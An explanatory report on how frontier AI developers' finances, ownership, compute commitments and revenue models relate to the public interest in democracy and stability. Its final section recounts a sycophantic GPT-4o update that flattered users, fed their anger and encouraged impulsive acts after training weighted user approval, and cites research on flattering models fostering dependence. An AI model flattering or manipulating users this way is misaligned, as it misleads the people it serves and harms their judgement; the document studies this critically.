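# Incentives of frontier AI developers and the public interest in democracy and long-term stability

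## What are the developers' interests, and what are the public's?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Perhaps ten companies fit the description, nearly all of them in the United States and China. They compete for customers, staff and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, noted that Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors about both a coming "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society" in the same document. If the company is right about both, what it and its rivals build, and how fast, matters to many people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

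### The companies

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, earns its money from subscriptions and from sales to businesses, and took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. In October 2025 the foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest.
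- Anthropic sells access to its Claude models. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all of it without votes, and the seven co-founders keep control, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported.
- Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising and also sells cloud computing and the Gemini models. Alphabet's shares trade publicly, and its two founders hold a majority of the votes.
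- Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lives almost entirely on advertising. Its shares trade publicly too, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes.
- SpaceX earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet, and early in 2026 it absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Elon Musk controls it. The company raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, a record that Anthropic's $81.3 billion then broke, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
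- Among the leading Chinese developers, Alibaba is a publicly traded retail and cloud computing group, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Both have released many models for anyone to download, and both charge for running them.

These owners' overlapping roles make "the company's interest" hard to define. Google profits when Claude does well because it owns shares in Anthropic, rents it computing power and keeps a fee on sales in its cloud marketplace, but it loses when Claude takes a customer from Gemini. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lichtenberg reported that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, sees deep conflicts of interest in them.

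### Three private aims

Market dominance is a share of customers, compute or talent large enough that competition from rivals does little to constrain the company. Even a company with most of a market is not dominant in this sense if its customers can quickly switch. Probably nobody dominated frontier AI in late 2026, because companies' fortunes still depended on their latest releases. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% over the three months of the third quarter, which would still be fast in most industries. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models. OpenAI had just recovered from its own slow spell, after its newer models and business products sold well.

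Strategic leverage is the bargaining power that a company or a state gains because others depend on the AI it controls. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that governments and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other, so they reject the usual picture of a tug-of-war. A state can strengthen a company with subsidies and priority access to chips, or weaken it with antitrust suits and export controls. A company can strengthen a state by supplying surveillance or military tools, or weaken it by threatening to move elsewhere. In Singapore, one of their examples, the technology industry produced 17.7% of economic output in 2024, which gives a government reason to hesitate before regulating that industry harshly. Companies also depend on states, since data centres often draw on electricity grids that states control. The evidence comes from case studies,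 which show how leverage works but don't measure how much any company has.

Shareholder value is the financial worth of a company to its owners, and ownership terms affect how much growth those owners have reason to want. Under OpenAI's earlier structure, any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed that cap, and every shareholder now holds ordinary equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors now have a financial reason to want the company to grow beyond the point where the cap would have stopped their returns from rising.

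The three aims can conflict. A company that sells below cost to win customers gives up profit now for dominance later, and its shareholders may never recover the money.

### Two public interests

Democracy has many definitions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses one from philosophy, in which democracy is collective decision-making with "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage. The paper adds that in practice the word also covers human rights, the rule of law and checks and balances. Democratic resilience is a democracy's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attempts to weaken it.

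Political scientists often split that ability into two stages. In the standard version, set out by Vanessa Boese and colleagues in *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), the first stage is to avoid any substantial decline. If that fails, the second is to stop the decline before the country ceases to be a democracy. The distinction matters because what helps at one stage may not help at the other. Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but that wealth gave no visible protection once a decline was under way. Democracies whose courts could restrain the government tended to be more resilient. Only about one in five democracies that began to decline averted breakdown, so a threat is serious even if it only starts a decline.

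The data behind that finding come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. It asks several experts on each country to rate, for each year, things like the fairness of elections or the harassment of journalists. A statistical model then combines the ratings and corrects for some experts being harsher than others. The project's index of electoral democracy runs from 0 to 1 and has five components: elected officials, voting rights, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five and half is their product, so a country that jails its journalists cannot fully make up for it by holding clean elections. Boese and colleagues count a decline as an episode if it starts with a drop of at least 0.01 in a year and totals at least 0.1, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.72 would not count.

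A national score is a crude way to judge AI companies. It cannot isolate what one company did, and a country that nobody has tried to subvert may score the same as one that fought off a serious attempt. The score's components are still useful as a list of places to look for damage.

Long-term stability means decades without catastrophic accidents, misuse or lasting concentrations of power. A society could change a great deal and remain stable in this sense. No index tracks this stability as V-Dem tracks democracy. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low, because a serious hazard can exist for years before it causes one.

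According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can spread to all of them at once. A developer's commercial success therefore matters for stability, because the more of the market it wins, the more applications its mistakes can affect.

The public's interests in democracy and long-term stability can also conflict. Restricting the most capable models to a few closely watched companies might prevent some misuse, but it would also give those companies and whoever watches them a great deal of power.

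### Why good people can produce bad results

An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one choice more attractive than another, whatever the chooser intends. On a wet morning, parents have an incentive to drive their children to school because it saves each family fifteen minutes and keeps everyone dry. The exhaust fumes and the danger to children on foot mostly affect other families. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people outside the decision. Even if every parent would prefer that all the children walked, a family that gave up driving on its own would get wet, lose the fifteen minutes and expose its child to everyone else's traffic, so they all drive. This is a collective-action problem, in which each person's best choice, given what the others do, leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

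The story could happen even if the parent likes children, so it helps to consider a company's intentions, incentives and conduct separately.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's *built to benefit everyone* states the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, though company law determines how much that duty binds them.

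Developers' incentives differ in part from the public's interest. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI, speeding up each further round, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. He also concludes that Anthropic would undertake pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it so that safety work can keep up, only if the whole industry did. A company might take this position because it would gladly slow down if its rivals did too, or because it has no wish to slow down and wants a respectable reason to give investors. The statement alone is not enough to tell which. Whether the company works for an industry-wide agreement, and what it gives up to get one, would help show its motive.

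Intent is hard to establish from the outside. Singh and Reuel acknowledge as a limitation of their study that they cannot tell whether AI companies undermine state power deliberately or as a by-product.

### When the interests diverge

A developer's interests diverge from the public's when the most profitable or advantageous choice for the company differs from the one the public would want. The divergence matters when the company puts its own interests first.

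A company might have a finished model and some doubts about its safety. If three more months of testing would cost it sales to a rival, but the public would prefer the testing, their interests diverge. The divergence matters if the company releases the model anyway. If the company waits and bears the loss, it has resisted the divergent incentive, which is evidence about its priorities. But if its customers are banks that would never buy an untested model, waiting is good business, and an outsider learns almost nothing about what the company would do if safety cost it money.

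Both halves of the test involve guesswork. The most profitable choice depends on the time horizon, since a delay that lowers profit this quarter may protect a reputation worth far more over ten years. Members of the public disagree with one another, so their wishes need measuring, for instance by surveys or citizens' panels, before anyone can cite them with confidence.

The interests of developers and the public often coincide. A hospital or an insurer that relies on a model suffers from its errors, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer, and the developer earns money by reducing harm. The labour market can also align these interests. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its safety mission, and the company warned investors that it could face low morale and departures if staff came to think it had abandoned that mission, as Nolan reported. Ovadya and colleagues argue that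 companies would also save money by letting the public decide some contested questions about AI, because regulation, forced break-ups and lost trust cost more, but they offer no financial accounts to support this prediction.

The same prospectus also includes an example of the company's interests diverging from the public's. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That share of the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of the year is roughly $1 billion. Violations are not necessarily dangerous, and Anthropic did find these customers and disclose the figure. But catching such customers sooner reduces the company's revenue, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk.

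### Does profit track public value?

People who hold the shareholder-first view expect a company's interests to diverge from the public's only rarely, or at least don't think it is the company's job to fix the divergence. The best-known statement of the view is the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. One argument for the view is that nobody has to buy a subscription, so a customer who pays for one presumably values it above its price. A company that makes a profit has therefore turned resources into something that people value more. On this reasoning, Anthropic's revenue, which grew more than thirteenfold in a year, is better evidence of public benefit than any mission statement.

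The other part of Friedman's argument is that an executive who gives up profit for a good cause is spending the owners' money on a purpose that no electorate chose. Friedman wanted elected governments to write the rules and companies to compete within them, without deception or fraud. This argument is stronger in AI than in most industries, because a handful of executives deciding what will benefit humanity are what Ovadya and colleagues call a unilateral authority, one that can decide without meaningful checks. Even someone who distrusts the profit motive may not want executives to replace it with their own judgement.

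The opposing view is that the reasoning about prices is valid but its conditions don't hold. A price reflects what a product is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller, but not how it affects everyone else. Bengio and colleagues list this among the market failures that may leave AI companies with too little reason to reduce risk. Companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, as many potential harms of AI are. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the cost of developing the product.

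Competition makes the problem worse, in their account, because a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Governments competing with one another may face the same trade-off. The law also doesn't reliably make the company pay for the harm it causes. Victims can sue, but they may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with the businesses that build on the model and with the users.

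Bengio and colleagues describe a mechanism but do not estimate its size. They acknowledge that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence about how well these work over time is limited. The passage therefore gives good grounds to expect developers' interests to diverge from the public's, but it cannot show that any given company has acted on such a divergence.

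The two views disagree less than they seem to, because Friedman's argument depends on rules that make companies pay for the harm they do to outsiders. Where such rules work, the shareholder-first view holds up fairly well. In frontier AI the rules are mostly unfinished, because capabilities improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. The argument weakens further if the companies help to write the rules.

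The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales raised a different objection in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Friedman assumed that owners who care about a cause can donate their profits to it. That works only if money can repair the damage afterwards about as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, which is doubtful for an oil spill and false for a catastrophe or the loss of democracy. OpenAI's structure is a practical test of this assumption. At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $167 billion, making the foundation the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation's declared priorities include disease research and reducing the downsides of AI. Nearly all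 of its wealth is OpenAI equity, so the money available to repair AI's harms depends on the value of a company that may cause some of them.

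## What do the money and the market demand of these companies?

Frontier developers have to pay for compute years before they know how much they will sell, and this timing creates most of the commercial pressure on them. Anthropic is the easiest to study because its October 2026 stock-market filing and later amendments show both its bills and its income.

### From the compute bill to the need for a leading model

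Data centres take years to plan, connect to the grid and fill with chips, so the companies that build them want long contracts from their tenants. A developer that rents at short notice pays far more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). For later years, the company has signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

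According to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (Ward, 2026), Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic pays for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. About $213.8 billion is in deals that include a right to terminate or depend on a condition, such as a supplier raising the money to build. But the $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed price.

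Anthropic's customers have promised very little in return. Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contractually promised about $10.8 billion in future revenue. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

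If revenue stopped growing at the third quarter's $17 billion, it would come to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's compute bill alone. After that year, the bill would average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and its listing raised another $81.3 billion. That would cover the gap for a few years. Stagnant revenue would therefore be slow to ruin the company, but falling revenue could ruin it much faster, and customers are free to cut their spending.

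Customers stay largely for the quality of the newest models. Anthropic attributed its growth to new models and products, and its third-quarter slowdown is consistent with that. A lead also fades, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by some months. A developer can therefore charge a premium only for capabilities that open-weight models don't yet offer. To keep that premium, it must train the next model, which takes more compute. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, by Kahn's figures. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's whole compute bill for the second quarter alone at $5.6 billion. Most of that quarter's compute must have gone to something other than serving paying customers, chiefly research and future models.

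Still, not every delay is ruinous, because a company that postpones a model keeps selling the old one. But it loses the growth the new model would have brought, and perhaps some customers to a rival, while its costs stay the same.

### Checking the figures

Commentators gave different totals for Anthropic's commitments because the October filing left the total blank and they had to add up the contracts themselves. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, about 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with leases of chips. Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both estimated about $800 billion. The official total in the November amendment is higher than any of these and includes deals signed after September and leases that have not started.

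Mowshowitz also called Anthropic profitable, but whether it is depends on the measure. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Under standard accounting rules, it made an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of about $80.7 billion over the same months. Nearly all of the net loss is an accounting charge, which arose because notes that convert into Anthropic's shares became more valuable as the company did. The cash figure is the most useful of the three for judging whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers.

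### The other companies' money

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its quarterly revenue has since risen to about three times the 2025 average, but outsiders cannot tell how far the gap has closed without full accounts for 2026. The size of its commitments is even less clear. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later CNBC reported that the company was giving investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may not be equally firm.

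Alphabet and Meta have advertising income that does not depend on having the best model at any given time, so a weak release hurts them less than it would hurt Anthropic. In 2025 Alphabet reported capital investments of about $91 billion on revenue of about $400 billion, and Meta reported about $72 billion on revenue of about $200 billion. Both planned to spend nearly twice as much in 2026. At this rate, AI uses up the cash that advertising brings in, and their shareholders will want a return on the spending.

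A developer with more chips than its customers need can recover some of its costs by renting them out, which slightly eases the financial pressure on it. For example, SpaceX disclosed in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) that its rival Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for compute until May 2029. SpaceX could otherwise use that capacity for its own Grok models. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Renting out chips would help much less in a general slump, when everyone would have chips to spare.

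### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. On 19 November they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Even the $1.5 trillion valuation in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) is about 22 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. Few people would pay that for a company they expected to stay the same size. One analyst set a target of $150 a share before trading began (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

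Disappointed shareholders cannot simply vote the founders out, but a falling share price would still hurt the company and its staff. Anthropic's staff own shares and could sell only 10% of them on the first day of trading, so their wealth now moves with each quarter's results. The company may also want to sell more shares or borrow for data centres, and a lower share price would make both more expensive.

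Preparing for a stock market listing may add to the pressure on these companies. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing was written to make it sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is partly a sales document and partly a defence against lawsuits, so this is better evidence of what the company thinks investors want than of how it will behave. OpenAI may soon have to appeal to public investors too. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and Parekh expects the listing in 2027.

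A listing can also ease the pressure, because the money raised gives Anthropic more time before it must depend on growth. The public can read about the company's commitments only because of disclosure rules.

### A few large firms, or many?

Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million, so the company with the most customers can spread that cost over the most people. The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that such economies of scale could tip the market towards a few firms, even though competition among the leaders was fierce when they wrote. Scarce chips also favour large companies, because a company that can commit to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity gets the cheap long-term contracts, while a smaller one has to pay the short-term price or go without.

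Cloud partnerships give the leading companies money and customers as well as chips. Habit and the work of switching then help keep those customers. A business that has built its software around one model, trained its staff on it and stored months of work in it has to redo some of that to leave. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, by a measure Rijo quotes from the filing. This growth suggests many had built Claude deeply into their work, though it could also mean they were trying it out on a wide range of tasks.

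Other forces keep the market open. Many programmers can switch models by changing a few lines of code. Prices also keep falling. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth. Lower prices benefit customers and show that no seller can charge what it likes. Over a longer period, however, they may make the market less open, because small developers that cannot cover their fixed costs will leave.

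Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The US authorities' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the whole market, their third-quarter revenues of $17 billion and $10 billion would give a score of about 5,300. If many small firms together matched those two companies' combined revenue, the score would be about 1,300. The actual score depends on how much of Google's and Meta's business counts as selling AI models, which is a matter of judgement.

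The index also doesn't show when the market leader changes. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 averaged a little over $3 billion a quarter, more than twice Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of that year. A year later Anthropic was well ahead. The score is the same whether or not two firms swap places, but both are under far more pressure when they do. Control of compute may be the better warning sign, since a company can keep its data centres for twenty years even if it loses customers within a month.

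### What competition authorities have found

The most detailed official evidence is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission. It draws on information that the staff used the commission's legal powers to obtain from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. In return for their investments, the cloud companies received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to limit whom the developers worked with. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, so a large part of a $4 billion investment, for example, may return to the cloud company as sales.

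The staff saw three ways this could harm competition. Other developers might struggle to get compute and engineers, the partners might find it costly to switch clouds, and the cloud companies might learn sensitive facts about a competitor. The study is strong evidence of what the contracts contained but much weaker evidence of their effects, and it did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

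Some of its evidence is also out of date. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring ended Microsoft's right to make the first offer for its compute business, and Anthropic now buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Each developer now depends less on a single partner, but as a group they still depend on a handful of very large suppliers. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone has grown to about $121.3 billion.

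In 2024 and 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify as mergers it could review. The authority ruled only on its jurisdiction, not on whether the deals did any harm, although companies sometimes cite such decisions as evidence that their deals are harmless.

Courts have gone further where AI touches an existing monopoly. In August 2024 the US judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. A year later he barred it from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app. He evidently thought Google might carry users' habits over from search to AI.

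### The markets on 14 September 2026

If growth matters so much, a credible threat to slow it should move share prices. Monday 14 September offered a rough test, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had called for slower development. The Nasdaq index fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell by more than 3% that morning, and the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell by between 5% and 6%. But Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, while Amazon fell by about 1.6%.

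Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, attributed the split to who pays for the data centres. In a slowdown the chipmakers lose orders, while their customers can stop building and keep earning from the data centres they already have. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that a pause by Anthropic and OpenAI would give Meta and others time to catch up. Luria's account implies that the large technology companies could welcome a slowdown that included them, whereas Ives's implies that they gain when others slow down and they don't.

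One morning's prices are not enough to tell which is right. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had reached 5%, and investors expected the central bank to raise rates that week. Such news tends to push most shares down together, so it may explain much of the fall in the index. It is a weaker explanation for why Alphabet rose while Marvell fell, although high interest rates hurt companies that rely on borrowed money more than those with plenty of cash.

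A price change also combines how likely investors think an event is with how much they think it would matter. A 6% fall is consistent with a 10% chance of losing 60% of a company's value or a 60% chance of losing 10%. Luria doubted that any slowdown was under way, because no company had announced a halt to training. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so the day's trading did not show how investors thought a slowdown would affect the two companies whose leaders had done most to prompt the discussion.

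### Why restraint is costly for governments too

A government that forced developers to slow down would also slow the building of data centres, which has become a large part of economic growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the US economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Furman cautioned that the economy would still have grown without the boom, because lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries. Much of the equipment is also imported, so part of the spending supports growth in other countries. Even if the boom's true contribution is much smaller than 92%, few finance ministers would want to end it in an election year.

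Savings are also exposed. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would destroy about $20 trillion of American households' wealth. Since then the developers have begun to sell shares to the public. Anthropic offered some of its shares through brokers that ordinary savers use, such as Charles Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). As more voters own shares in these companies, more of them lose money when a government restrains the companies, while the people whom the restraint saves from an accident cannot know that they benefited.

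The developers' contracts make more companies depend on the same growth. Anthropic's suppliers expect income from its commitments, and some of them must still borrow to build what they have promised. A slowdown at one developer could therefore affect builders, power companies and lenders. But by Luria's argument, the largest technology companies would have more cash if they stopped building. A government planning a slowdown would want to know which effect is larger, and the evidence from September is too thin to show that.

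### Can the companies lose?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the largest technology companies have rigged the AI market so that they win whatever happens. The argument has considerable merit. Alphabet, for instance, can profit from Anthropic's success as well as its own. Investors can also avoid losses when a developer fails. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer that had raised over $1 billion, and paid a licence fee that reportedly gave Inflection's investors their money back with a small profit.

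Anthropic and OpenAI are much less financially secure. Anthropic must pay for most of its capacity even if nobody uses it, and OpenAI spent well over twice what it earned in 2025. Their suppliers also bear some risk. A $121.3 billion take-or-pay contract is valuable to Google only while Anthropic can pay, and a developer in serious financial trouble would probably ask for new terms.

Governments could rescue a failing developer, but none has promised to. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might guarantee some of the borrowing for chips, then withdrew the remark within a day. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout. The government might change its position if banks, hospitals and the armed forces relied on the failing company.

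The institute's claim therefore fits Alphabet and Microsoft fairly well but the specialised developers badly. This affects what outsiders can reasonably ask of each. A company that will do well either way can hold back a doubtful model without much harm to itself, so it has little excuse for releasing one, whereas a company that might fail has a stronger commercial reason to risk releasing it.

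## How do commercial aims shape the models themselves?

The pressure to grow affects a model through the choices its developer makes in training. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Its developer then refines it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Commercial aims can affect how much weight the developer gives each signal, which skills it devotes compute to and which finished version it releases.

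### What each way of charging rewards

A subscriber pays the same fee for ten questions a month or a thousand, while the company pays for the computing behind every answer. Subscriptions therefore reward developers for making a model that is cheap to run and that people like enough to renew, but don't directly reward them for long hours of use. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected. User approval still matters a great deal, since someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot may renew whether or not its advice was good.

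Programmers and many businesses pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. They come back if it finishes their tasks, but the developer earns more per task if the model is long-winded. Customers can limit this incentive by comparing what two suppliers charge for the same job.

When an AI company sells advertising, each extra message is another chance to show an ad, so the company gains when users spend more time with its model. It gains most from conversations about things to buy.

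The person who signs a company-wide contract is usually not the one using the chatbot. A manager choosing software for 5,000 staff looks at finished work, security and price, so flattery does less to win the sale. PitchBook (2026) attributed about 80% of Anthropic's revenue to businesses, so Anthropic has less to gain than OpenAI from a flattering chatbot, whatever the character of the people who run either company. Still, developers often sell the same model in several of these ways, so behavior it learns for one group of customers can reach the others.

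### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be markedly sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

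The update combined several changes that had looked good separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

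The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the users' approval and released the update. It had used user approval in both training and testing the model, so a fault that raised approval was likely to get through both.

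The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests looked good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. OpenAI wrote this account itself within a week, and outsiders cannot check whether the thumbs-up signal mattered as much as the company suggests. The account is more credible on the decision to release the update, which OpenAI admitted was wrong.

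### Flattery and engagement since then

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' conduct about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that removes flattery may therefore lose some approval, although the experiments measured stated intentions rather than subscription renewals.

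OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

There is little public data on how much time people spend using AI products. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported OpenAI's statement that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Fifteen minutes is far less than teenagers typically spend on social media, but an average can hide a small group of very heavy users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that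 would be 1.2 million people. If the company published the daily hours of its heaviest 1% of users each year, outsiders could judge much better whether its products are becoming harder to stop using.

### Advertising in chatbots

Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. In May 2025, OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed, as Digiday recounted. In February 2026 the company began showing ads to American adults on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. By August it had extended them to several other countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

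Microsoft put ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023, before OpenAI put any in its own. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. This costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI because most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses.

In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo promised that ads would not influence answers and that the company would label them clearly and never sell users' data to advertisers. Simo also wrote that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent and puts user trust ahead of revenue. The system matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads. It shows no ads to users it estimates to be under 18, or near topics such as health or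 politics.

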